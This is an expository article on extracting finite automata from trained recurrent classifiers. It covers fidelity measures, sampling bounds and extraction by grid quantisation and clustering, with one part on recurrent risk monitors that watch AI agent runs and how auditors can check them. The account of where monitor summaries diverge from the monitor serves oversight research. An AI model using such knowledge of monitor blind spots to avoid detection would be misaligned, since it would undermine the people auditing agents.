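# Extracting finite automata from trained recurrent networks for audit: state counts, fidelity and the cost of exactness

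## What are recurrent classifiers and finite automata, and why turn one into the other?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it updates a vector of numbers that serves as its memory. Engineers use these networks to classify sequences, for example to decide whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar or whether a running process is heading for failure. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can also classify sequences, but it is much simpler, with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Automaton extraction means building a DFA from a trained recurrent network. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s, mainly because a person can read a short table but not a vector of several hundred numbers.

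### The recurrent classifier

Write $x_t$ for the item that arrives at step $t$ and $h_t$ for the memory vector after that item. This vector is the network's hidden state. One equation governs how it changes:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Training sets the parameters of $f$, and the hidden state starts at a fixed vector $h_0$. A second function, the readout, turns the hidden state into an answer. When the only answers are "accept" and "reject", Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav call the pair of functions an RNN-acceptor in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). The plainest design is the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1988. Its $f$ multiplies the new item and the old hidden state by separate weight matrices, adds the results and squashes every entry into a fixed range.

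Most later work uses two more elaborate cells. At every step, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, that determine how much of the old hidden state to keep and how much to overwrite. A long short-term memory cell (LSTM) has a second memory vector alongside the hidden state, with separate gates for erasing, writing and reading it.

The definition does not limit the number of different hidden states, and a new string may well produce a vector that no earlier string produced. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, attribute the difficulty of explaining these networks to this memory, which is continuous, high-dimensional and updated through complicated gating. They also suspected that the vectors often encode only a few discrete facts. Their best example is a network that plays the Atari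 game Pong perfectly. When they reduced it to a finite machine, the machine had three memory states, and each kind of observation led to the same state whatever had come before, so the network was not using its memory.

### The automaton

A DFA is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. $Q$ is a finite set of states, and $\Sigma$ is a finite alphabet of symbols. The transition function $\delta$ maps each pair of a state and a symbol to one next state. The automaton starts in state $q_0$ and accepts a string if it is in a state in $F$ after reading the whole string.

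For example, one automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", and only "odd" is accepting. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the string 1011, the automaton goes from "even" to "odd", stays in "odd" on the 0, returns to "even" and ends in "odd". It therefore accepts the string, which has three 1s.

Each part of the automaton corresponds to a part of the network. Its states correspond to the hidden states, $\delta$ to $f$, $q_0$ to $h_0$, and the set $F$ to the readout. Weiss and colleagues note that one can already regard an RNN-acceptor as a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one.

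A toy recurrent network with a single number for memory shows how such networks resemble finite automata and how they differ. Its hidden state starts at 0 and is updated by $h_t = (h_{t-1} - x_t)^2$, and the network accepts whenever $h_t$ exceeds 0.5. On strings of 0s and 1s, the hidden state is always 0 or 1, and the network computes parity without error, accepting exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. Suppose the hidden state starts at 0.05 instead, the sort of small imprecision that training leaves behind. After a 1, it is about 0.90. Each further 0 squares it, giving 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.44. The network therefore accepts 1, 10 and 100 but rejects 1000, although all four strings contain a single 1. Testing it only on the first three would not reveal the error.

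Real networks show a milder version of this. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained 25 networks with eight hidden units each on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of the strings of up to 15 symbols, 4.61% of random strings of 100 symbols and 4.59% of those of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles attributed the increase in errors to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer.

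A finite automaton can always be turned into a recurrent network. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that any automaton with $n$ states can be simulated by a second-order network with $n + 1$ neurons. Second-order networks update their hidden state by multiplying its entries by those of the input. Whether an automaton can reproduce the behavior of a given trained network, however, depends on what the network has learned.

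### How many states a language needs

In this field a language is a set of strings. A language is regular if some DFA recognises it, meaning that the DFA accepts every string in the set and no others. Many DFAs can recognise the same language, because one can always add redundant states. The smallest is the minimal automaton, which is unique up to the naming of its states. Standard algorithms, such as John Hopcroft's from 1971, reduce any DFA to its minimal form.

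A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 gives the number of states in the minimal automaton. A continuation separates two prefixes, or beginnings of strings, if adding it to both yields one string inside the language and one outside. Two prefixes need different states exactly when some continuation separates them. If we group together all prefixes that no continuation separates, the number of groups equals the number of states in the minimal automaton. If there are infinitely many groups, the language is not regular and no DFA recognises it.

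An automaton that reaches the same state after two prefixes will treat every continuation of them alike, so separable prefixes need different states. One state per group is enough, because adding the same symbol to two prefixes in the same group gives two prefixes that also share a group.

The minimal automaton for the language of all strings that do not contain 000 has four states, because prefixes fall into four groups, represented by the empty prefix, 0, 00 and 000. The continuation 00 separates the empty prefix from 0, since 00 is allowed and 000 is not. The continuation 0 separates both of them from 00. The empty continuation separates 000 from the other three, since 000 is already rejected. Any other prefix behaves like one of these four, depending on how many 0s it ends in and whether 000 has already occurred. The state for 000 is a sink, which means that it rejects and no symbol leads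 out of it. Some authors leave the sink out when they count states, so published counts can differ by one for this reason alone.

Balanced parentheses are an example of the infinite case. Prefixes made of different numbers of opening parentheses are all separable, because $k$ closing parentheses complete only the prefix with $k$ opening ones. A finite automaton can therefore handle nesting only up to some fixed depth $d$, for which it needs $d + 2$ states, including the sink.

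The theorem applies to the network as well as to the task. A trained recurrent classifier accepts some set of strings, and that set has its own groups, possibly very many, whatever language the network was meant to learn. If a network has learned a four-state language almost perfectly, an automaton that describes it exactly may still need far more than four states, because it must reproduce every systematic mistake, and each one requires a further distinction between strings.

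### The Tomita grammars

To judge an extraction method, researchers need networks for which they know the correct automaton. They usually use networks trained on seven small languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The state counts below are for the minimal automata, including any sink state, as listed in *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024).

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Minimal state count | Has a sink? |
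|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | yes |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 | yes |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | yes |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | no |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | no |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 | yes |

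The literature contains two small discrepancies. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the range as three to six states, which cannot be right because grammar 1 needs only two states, one accepting state and a sink. Weiss and colleagues' formal expression for grammar 3 is stricter than the usual wording. It excludes 100110, in which an odd run of 0s comes after an odd run of 1s, but not directly after it. Both versions need five states.

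The state count is a poor guide to how hard these languages are for a network. Grammar 6, for example, is among the hard ones despite having only three states. Grammar 1 accepts a single string of each length, so it rejects almost all strings. Grammar 5 accepts half of all strings of any even length, and flipping any one digit of an accepted string makes it rejected. Wang and colleagues rank grammars by how evenly they split strings into accepted and rejected. They found that for most types of recurrent network, extraction got worse as the split became more even.

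Seven languages with at most five states each are a modest test bed, and success on them is weak evidence about networks trained on messy data. They are useful because the correct automaton for each is known. Wang and colleagues point out that for most real data it is unclear whether a true automaton exists at all.

### Early history

Marvin Minsky discussed neural networks as automata in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, before there was any method for extracting an automaton from a network. The modern work builds on an experiment by Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small grammar, then tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It made no mistakes. When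 they grouped the hidden states by similarity, the groups corresponded to the nodes of the grammar, which are the states of its automaton. They also found that a network with more hidden units than the task required could classify just as well even though its hidden states no longer grouped by node, a complication that remains in the field. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated a method for extracting an automaton from a trained network, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted complete DFAs. By 1996 Omlin and Giles were studying the quality of the extracted rules. Their method divided the space of hidden states into boxes (quantisation), and one network could yield several different automata depending on the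 size of the boxes, so they needed a rule for choosing among them.

### Monitors, and what an auditor wants from a summary

A monitor is a model that reads a running process step by step and scores the risk that the process is going wrong. At each step it has only the prefix, the part of the run so far. A recurrent network suits this job because updating the score takes the same amount of computation at every step, however long the run.

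A current example is the monitor that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Their system turns each step into a record of what the agent did and what came back, and maps the record to a small set of learned event types. A GRU reads the events. Its readout is a risk score between 0 and 1,

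$$r_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into that range. The score estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, or at any later point if the user sets no limit. The monitor raises an alert when the score first reaches a threshold. Nobody labelled individual steps as good or bad; Huang and colleagues derived the training targets from the final success or failure of each recorded run.

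Because the hidden state carries the history, the same event can indicate little risk in one run and high risk in another. This helps prediction but makes it harder to decide whether to trust the monitor. An alert at step 13 includes a number but doesn't show which earlier steps mattered.

A finite automaton would help such an auditor, first, because people can read it. If it has a few dozen states or fewer, the auditor can print the whole table and look for oddities, such as a low-risk state that the process reaches after repeated errors. For this purpose, each state has a risk value instead of just accept or reject.

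The auditor can also replay a particular case by feeding a run's recorded events through the automaton, which gives a path of states that can be read alongside the log. Huang and colleagues do this with two attempts at the same phone-support task. The two paths begin alike and then diverge. The failed run enters an alert state at step 13, seven steps before it ends, and returns to that state after further repairs fail.

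Having finitely many states matters most for checking rules, because a program can go through them all, which it can't do with vectors of real numbers. Suppose the monitor must stay on alert after a failed payment until a payment succeeds. An auditor can write this rule as a small automaton and run it alongside the extracted one. If the extracted automaton has 30 states and the rule has 3, there are at most 90 combinations, and a program can visit every reachable one and report any that breaks the rule. This check covers runs of every length, including runs that nobody has recorded.

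All of this, however, describes the automaton. It applies to the monitor only on sequences where the two give the same answer. The automaton's fidelity is the share of test sequences on which they agree. A proof about the monitor itself would require agreement on every possible sequence, which is a much stronger condition. The toy parity network shows how easily a few short tests can miss a disagreement.

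## How is the agreement between an automaton and its network measured?

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network agree. For an automaton $A$, a network $N$ and a finite set $X$ of test strings,

$$\text{fidelity}(A, N; X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : A(x) = N(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, give an equivalent formula. The correct answer for $x$ appears nowhere in it. Accuracy compares a single model $M$ with the correct label $y(x)$:

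$$\text{accuracy}(M; X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x) = y(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

### Fidelity and accuracy

When there are only two possible answers, the automaton and the network disagree on exactly those strings where one is right and the other wrong. Write $e_A$ and $e_N$ for their error rates and $e_{AN}$ for the share of strings that both get wrong. Then

$$1 - \text{fidelity} = e_A + e_N - 2e_{AN}$$

If the automaton makes no errors, its fidelity equals the network's accuracy, however low that is.

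Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report an extreme case in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a network on Tomita grammar 3, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols, and stopped after ten passes through the data. The network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9.1% of strings of 200 symbols. (Their table's heading is "errors", but their discussion treats the figures as accuracies.) The automaton they extracted from the network made no mistakes on the long strings, so its fidelity there was also 9.1%. Nearly all random strings of that length violate the grammar, so the network was accepting about nine-tenths of the strings it should have rejected.

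This automaton describes the grammar correctly but does not reproduce the network's failure on long strings. An engineer who wants a good classifier should therefore use it in place of the network, but an auditor can't, because the network is the model in use.

The opposite also happens. In their verification paper, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings. Without this noise, the network and the automaton both tended to be perfect on the test set, which makes fidelity trivially 1. One type of network, which multiplies its input and hidden state together, still classified 99% of strings from grammar 7 correctly, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with it on only 40% of them in the single trial they report. By the equation above, that automaton was right on at most about 41% of the strings. Dividing the hidden states into more groups improved the agreement, so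 the extraction was at least partly at fault.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) distinguishes two reasons for extracting automata, which are to understand how networks represent a language and to obtain a good approximation of the automaton behind the training data. For the second purpose, researchers often report either accuracy or the share of attempts that yield a fully accurate automaton, but neither figure measures agreement with the network.

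Papers use the word "fidelity" for different measures. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as a sum of absolute differences between outputs. That sum would be 0 for perfect agreement, but the best scores in the paper are 100, presumably after some rescaling. Huang and colleagues use "fidelity F1" for a measure of how well alerts match.

### On a sample, up to a length, on every string

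Fidelity measures agreement only on the strings in $X$. A stronger requirement is agreement on every string up to some length, and the strongest is exactness, which is agreement on every string.

A monitor might flag any binary string with ten 1s in a row, where a 1 could stand for a failed step. Its minimal automaton has eleven states. Ten count the current run of 1s, from zero to nine, and the eleventh means that a run of ten has occurred. One possible replacement for the monitor is a one-state automaton that never flags anything.

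On uniform random strings of length 20, the one-state automaton and the network rarely disagree. A run of ten 1s can begin at the first symbol, with probability 1/1024. Otherwise it must begin right after a 0, at one of the positions from 2 to 11, with probability 1/2048 for each. The total is 12/2048, or about 0.6%. The automaton thus has a fidelity of 99.4%, even though it is wrong on every string that contains such a run.

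The automaton and the monitor agree on all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols, including the empty string, and disagree on exactly one string of ten symbols. An exhaustive check must therefore cover strings of up to ten symbols, 2,047 in all, to be certain of finding the difference.

If two finite automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states differ, they differ on some string of at most $n_1 + n_2 - 2$ symbols, so testing every string up to that length is enough. The bound follows from sorting the states of both automata into accepting and rejecting groups, then splitting the groups by which longer continuations their states accept. Each time the allowed length grows by one symbol, at least one group must split, or no group will split again. The $n_1 + n_2$ states start in two groups, so there can be at most $n_1 + n_2 - 2$ further splits. In the example the limit is $11 + 1 - 2 = 10$, which is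 the length of the shortest disagreement. For a trained network there is usually no known $n_2$, so models that agree up to a given length could still disagree on longer strings.

In *Tensorized Automata*, Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026) compile task descriptions into small finite machines. They compare some of these machines with the intended language on every string of up to six symbols, which is 5,461 strings with their four-letter alphabet. They warn that this test alone does not establish equivalence. In a separate experiment, they use minimal automata to check agreement on all strings, which is possible because everything they compare is finite.

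The computation needed for an exhaustive check also grows quickly with sequence length. On three of their four benchmarks, Huang and colleagues sort the steps of AI agents into 16 event types. There are about 18 million possible sequences of up to six such events, and more than a trillion of exactly ten. The average run length on these benchmarks ranges from 9 to 32 steps.

An automaton is exact only if it agrees with the network on every input string, however long. One disagreement is enough to rule this out, but testing a finite number of strings can't prove it without further knowledge of the network. Proofs of exactness are hard to obtain, and most evaluations rely on samples instead.

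### What a clean random test guarantees

Suppose that someone draws $m$ test strings independently from a fixed distribution and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were above $\varepsilon$, each string would miss it with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$, and all $m$ strings would miss it with probability below

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the rate of disagreement is at most

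$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3.0, so 300 strings without a disagreement give a bound of 1%. This means that an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings will pass the test less than one time in twenty. The 95% isn't the probability that a particular automaton is within the limit, given that it passed.

The one-state automaton passes this test with probability $(1 - 12/2048)^{300}$, or about 17%. The guarantee still holds, since a disagreement rate of 0.6% is below 1%, but the permitted 1% is large enough to include every string the monitor is meant to flag. Detecting a disagreement 95% of the time would take about 510 strings, and rarer events would take more. If the monitor flagged only an unbroken run of twenty 1s, the tester would need more than three million strings of length 20. Weiss and colleagues cite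 this slowness as a drawback of random sampling when the automaton and the network are already similar.

The formula covers one test of one automaton. Some extraction algorithms propose a series of automata and use random strings to stand in for an equivalence query, which asks whether the latest proposal matches the network. Each new proposal is another chance for a bad automaton to pass. For the $i$-th proposal, da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, therefore draw

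$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

samples. The extra term halves the permitted chance of error with each proposal, so that the chances add up to no more than $\delta$ however many proposals there are. With the same 1% and 95%, the first proposal needs 369 samples and the tenth 993. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) credits the formula to Dana Angluin and contrasts its guarantee with exact identification, which requires truthful answers to equivalence queries.

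The bound is weaker if the sample contains disagreements. With 15 disagreements in 300 strings, the observed fidelity is 95%, and an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of just under 8% on the true disagreement rate, with 95% confidence.

All these bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the test strings. The table shows the fidelity of the one-state automaton changing with that distribution, although the automaton and the monitor stay the same.

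| How the strings arise | Share with ten 1s in a row | Fidelity of the one-state automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 9 symbols, any distribution | 0% | 100% |
| 20 symbols, half of them 1s on average | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 20 symbols, 70% of them 1s on average | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 symbols, half of them 1s on average | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| 20 symbols, 90% of them 1s on average | 69.7% | 30.3% |

If a 1 means a failed step, a process stuck in a loop will produce far more 1s than a fair coin. A tester who generated test strings by coin flips would report 99.4% agreement for an automaton that is wrong about most such runs.

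The test strings must also be drawn independently of the extraction. Da Silva and Yovine, who extract grammars for nested languages, record whether the network accepts any badly nested strings that come up during learning. One accepted string proves that the network's language is outside the class they set out to learn. Finding none doesn't bound how often the network accepts such strings, because the algorithm's progress determined which ones it tried. Da Silva and Yovine point out that estimating this rate would need a separate sampler for badly nested strings.

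The same remedy works for the ten-ones monitor. A tester can run the monitor on random strings, keep only those it flags, and compare the automaton with the monitor on these. On average, it takes about 171 random strings to find one that the monitor flags, and the first one is enough to show that the one-state automaton is wrong. If flagged strings are too rare to find by random sampling, the tester has to construct them or take them from recorded failures.

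A further problem with recorded runs is that prefixes of the same run are not independent. Huang and colleagues test on 16,851 prefixes from only 1,083 runs of $\tau^2$-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. If an automaton and a network agreed on all of these prefixes, taking $m$ to be the number of prefixes would give an upper bound of about 0.02% on the disagreement rate at 95% confidence. Counting runs instead would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of runs with any disagreement. Even this is optimistic, because many of the runs are attempts at the same tasks.

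### When the network outputs a risk score

A monitor's risk score almost never exactly equals the risk value of the automaton's current state, so counting identical outputs would be pointless. An alternative is to count the prefixes on which both models alert or neither does, but if alerts are rare, an automaton that never alerts will again score highly.

Huang and colleagues use measures based on precision and recall, which give no credit for agreement on negatives. For the scores themselves, they use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A prefix is positive if the run fails within the chosen number of further steps. With all test prefixes sorted from the highest score to the lowest, the precision at each positive prefix is the share of prefixes down to that point that are positive. The AUPRC is the average of these precisions. If the order is positive, negative, positive,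 negative, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the AUPRC is 0.83. A model that gives every prefix the same score has an AUPRC equal to the overall share of positives.

To compare the automaton with its network, they divide one AUPRC by the other:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUPRC of the automaton}}{\text{AUPRC of the network}}$$

This ratio looks better when positives are common. On SkillsBench, another of their benchmarks, 76.9% of test prefixes are positive when the monitor predicts failure at any later point. The network has an AUPRC of 0.967 and the automaton 0.939, a retention of 97%. But an uninformative constant score would retain 80%. If we subtract the chance level of 0.769 from both figures, the automaton keeps 86% of the network's advantage over chance. When the monitor predicts failure only within the next three steps, 8.7% of prefixes are positive and retention is 86%, and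 the same correction lowers it only to 83%. Most of the apparent difference between the two settings therefore comes from the share of positives.

A more basic limitation is that retention compares two accuracies. Each AUPRC measures how well one model ranks prefixes against the true outcomes, so two models can have the same AUPRC but rank the prefixes quite differently. Suppose prefixes A and B lead to failure, and C and D do not. The network ranks them A, C, B, D and the automaton ranks them B, D, A, C. Both have an AUPRC of 0.83, so retention is 100%. But if each model alerts on its top two prefixes, they share no alerts, because the network alerts on A and C and the automaton on B and D.

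Retention also doesn't measure whether a usable alert threshold exists. An automaton with a dozen states has at most a dozen different scores, so lowering the threshold past a state's risk value flags every prefix in that state at once. If too many successful runs pass through the riskiest state, any threshold low enough to produce an alert will exceed the permitted false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues found automata for web-browsing agents that retained 90–97% of the network's AUPRC but never raised an alert under a 10% false-alarm limit.

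To compare the alerts directly, they take the network's alerts as the reference. Write $a_N = 1$ if the network alerts on a prefix and $a_A = 1$ if the automaton does. Then

$$\text{alert recall} = \Pr(a_A = 1 \mid a_N = 1), \qquad \text{alert precision} = \Pr(a_N = 1 \mid a_A = 1)$$

Recall is the share of the network's alerts that the automaton reproduces, and precision is the share of the automaton's alerts that the network also raises. The "fidelity F1" is the harmonic mean of the two. In the ten-ones example, the one-state automaton reproduces none of the network's alerts, so its alert recall is zero even though its fidelity is 99.4%.

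These figures measure agreement with the network, not whether the alerts are correct. The automaton's score goes up when it reproduces one of the network's false alarms, and it doesn't change when both models miss a failure.

They also depend on how one chooses which of the automaton's states raise an alert. Huang and colleagues rank the states by how often the network alerts in them, choose the cutoff that gives the highest F1 on a separate set of calibration runs, and keep it fixed for the test. They place no limit on false alarms when choosing the cutoff. The result measures how closely the automaton can imitate the network's alerts, but an automaton with its own risk threshold may behave quite differently. On SkillsBench, allowing many more states made it much easier to find a usable risk threshold but did not bring the alerts any closer to the network's.

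Precision and recall need to be read together, alongside the network's alert rate. An automaton that alerts on every prefix has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of prefixes on which the network alerts. Its F1 is 0.33 if that share is 20% and 0.75 if it is 60%.

Pooling all prefixes gives long runs more weight and obscures when an alert first appears, which is what an operator who wants to intervene needs to know. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the average delay between the network's first alert and the automaton's. This average includes only runs in which both models alert, and early and late alerts can cancel out. An automaton that is five steps early in half of these runs and five steps late in the other half has an average delay of zero.

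## How is an automaton built from the network's hidden states?

A trained network may produce a new hidden state for every new string, so building a finite automaton from it requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same. In a network that has learned a regular language well, the hidden states tend to form separate clumps, and each symbol moves the network from one clump to another. If each clump becomes a state, the moves between clumps give the transition table.

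The difficulty is deciding where to draw boundaries in the hidden-state space. A missing boundary is worse than an unnecessary one, because the automaton then treats two prefixes alike when the network does not. An unnecessary boundary usually does little harm, since minimisation removes redundant states afterwards.

### Cutting the space into cells

Quantisation puts the boundaries on a regular grid. Omlin and Giles worked with networks whose hidden units take values between 0 and 1. They divided the range of each unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes, or cells. One of the units doubles as the readout, and a hidden state counts as accepting if that unit exceeds 0.5. The algorithm then searches outwards from the start:

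1. Make the cell that contains $h_0$ the start state, with $h_0$ as its representative.
2. From each representative, run the network for one step on every symbol and note the cell in which the new hidden state falls.
3. If that cell is new, add a state for it and make the hidden state that reached it the representative. If the cell already has a state, record only the transition.
4. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol, and minimise the result.

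A worked example with two hidden units and $q = 3$ has nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. The resulting six-state automaton accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000, which is Tomita grammar 4. Minimisation reduces the number of states further.

With $d$ hidden units there are $q^d$ cells. A network with 16 units has 65,536 cells at $q = 2$ and about 43 million at $q = 3$. With 100 units, even $q = 2$ gives about $10^{30}$. The search is feasible only because the network usually visits a small fraction of these cells, which is not guaranteed.

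The choice of $q$ also affects which automaton is extracted. From one network trained on 1,000 strings, Omlin and Giles obtained three different minimal automata with $q$ set to 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the training strings correctly, but only the smallest, from $q = 3$, also classified all other strings correctly. They therefore recommend raising $q$ from 2 and keeping the first automaton that is consistent with the training set, meaning that it makes no errors there. The table gives average error rates for their 25 networks, each trained on 1,000 strings, and for automata extracted from them with $q$ from 2 to 10.

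| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

With only 50 training strings, the rule stopped helping, and all the consistent automata were wrong on roughly 40% of strings.

These errors are counted against the true grammar, not against the network's answers. On the longest strings, the smallest automaton makes almost none of the networks' errors, so it must disagree with the networks about 4.6% of the time. An auditor could keep the procedure but choose $q$ by comparing the automata with the network's answers instead of the correct labels.

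### A trace on the parity network

The toy parity network that starts at 0.05 is small enough to work through by hand. It updates its hidden state by $h_t = (h_{t-1} - x_t)^2$, accepts a string if the final state is above 0.5, and wrongly rejects the string 1000.

With $q = 2$ there is a lower cell, up to 0.5, and an upper cell. The start value of 0.05 is in the lower cell, which becomes a rejecting state. Reading a 0 gives 0.0025, which is still in the lower cell. Reading a 1 gives 0.90, which adds the upper cell as an accepting state. From 0.90, reading a 0 gives 0.81, which is in the same cell, and reading a 1 gives 0.01, which is in the lower cell. Every transition is now known, so the search stops with the two-state automaton for parity.

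This automaton computes parity perfectly, unlike the network. The network rejects 1000, but the automaton accepts it because the search took only one step from 0.90, to 0.81. Since 0.81 fell in a cell that already had a representative, the search did not continue to 0.66 and 0.44. The same thing happens when $q$ is 3, 4 or 5. At $q = 6$ the cells are narrow enough to separate 0.90 from 0.81, and the search finds six states.

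| State | Representative | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0.05 | reject | 0.00, A | 0.90, B |
| B | 0.90 | accept | 0.81, C | 0.01, A |
| C | 0.81 | accept | 0.66, D | 0.03, A |
| D | 0.66 | accept | 0.44, E | 0.11, A |
| E | 0.44 | reject | 0.19, F | 0.31, F |
| F | 0.19 | reject | 0.04, A | 0.65, D |

On 1000 this automaton goes through B, C and D to E and rejects, as the network does. But it rejects 111000, which the network accepts. The automaton is in B after both 1 and 111, while the network's hidden state is 0.90 after 1 and 0.98 after 111, and it fades more slowly from 0.98.

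With a finer grid, the automaton would match the network on this string but not on others. After the prefix 1, the network accepts two further 0s before it rejects. After 01 it accepts seven, after 001 fifteen, and the number keeps growing with each additional 0 at the front. Any two of these prefixes can therefore be distinguished by appending some number of 0s, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the network's language is not regular and no finite automaton matches it exactly.

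### Grouping hidden states into clusters

Unlike a grid, the k-means algorithm divides the space according to where the hidden states lie. It places $k$ centres among a sample of hidden states, assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the hidden states assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) applied k-means to networks with four or five hidden units that had learned automata of two to seven states. The results were more reliable when $k$ was much larger than the number of states needed, for example 20, and minimisation then removed the surplus states.

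To find the transitions, Zeng and colleagues set the network's hidden state to the centre of a cluster, fed in one symbol and took the centre nearest to the resulting state. This always gives exactly one next state. However, a centre is an average, and the network may never produce that vector on any real string.

In their evaluation of rule extraction, Wang and colleagues ran the network on a set of strings and recorded which cluster it moved to after each symbol. They kept only the most frequent destination for each pair of cluster and symbol, then minimised the resulting automaton.

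Discarding transitions can greatly reduce fidelity. For the language without 000, suppose that one cluster contains the hidden states after a single 0 and those after two 0s. Both kinds are accepting, and both lead to the same state on a 1. On another 0, the first kind moves to the second kind and so stays in the cluster, but the second kind moves to the sink. In random strings, the first kind occurs about twice as often as the second, because a single 0 is followed by another 0 only half the time. The vote is therefore two to one for staying in the cluster, so the automaton never reaches the sink and accepts every string. If the network is perfect, the automaton agrees with it on only about 32% of strings of 15 symbols.

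K-means groups hidden states only by distance, so a cluster may contain states that move to different clusters on the same symbol. The transition counts then make the network's next state look random, although the network is deterministic. Using more clusters (a larger $k$) makes such mixed clusters less likely. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) repairs them directly. It extracts transducers, which are automata that write an output string while reading an input, for tasks such as forming the plural of a noun. If members of one cluster go to different clusters on the same symbol, and each destination is common enough, the method trains a small classifier to divide the cluster. It drops rare conflicts, as in a vote.

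### How reliable is clustering?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on second-order networks for the seven Tomita grammars. They trained ten networks per grammar on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. Each network had a different random starting vector, partly to test John Kolen's argument that extraction is sensitive to the starting point. They then ran the extraction on each network with every $k$ from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts per grammar. An attempt succeeded if the automaton classified every string in the test set correctly. On average, 75% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1.

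The 75% average depends heavily on the range of $k$. For grammars 3 and 7, whose minimal automata have five states, attempts with $k$ = 3 or 4 could not have succeeded. In most grammars, accuracy was low and variable for $k$ below 8, and above that the choice of starting vector made little difference. The average therefore doesn't estimate how often the method works when $k$ starts large.

Some of the correct automata also had more states than the grammar requires. They had six states instead of the minimal five for grammar 3, five instead of four for grammar 4, and seven instead of five for grammar 7. Wang and colleagues trace the extra states to the training data, which contained no strings shorter than three symbols. The automata encoded this minimum length as if it were part of the language. The extra states give an auditor useful information about the network, although they look like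 a defect if the aim is to recover the grammar.

Automata were harder to extract from small networks. On grammar 3, a network with five hidden units yielded no correct automaton for any $k$, while networks with more than ten units worked with a wider range of $k$. Two networks with nine units, trained on grammars 3 and 4, classified all the short test strings correctly, but the extracted automata classified only 93% and 98% of them correctly. Because the networks made no errors on these strings, these figures are also the automata's fidelity. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes as the strings got longer and the automata made fewer.

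In 14 of the 15 networks that Zeng and colleagues examined, the clusters of hidden states were clear on strings not much longer than those used in training, but on longer strings they drifted together until they were indistinguishable. An automaton built from the short strings keeps its states distinct however long the input is, so it does not reproduce this failure.

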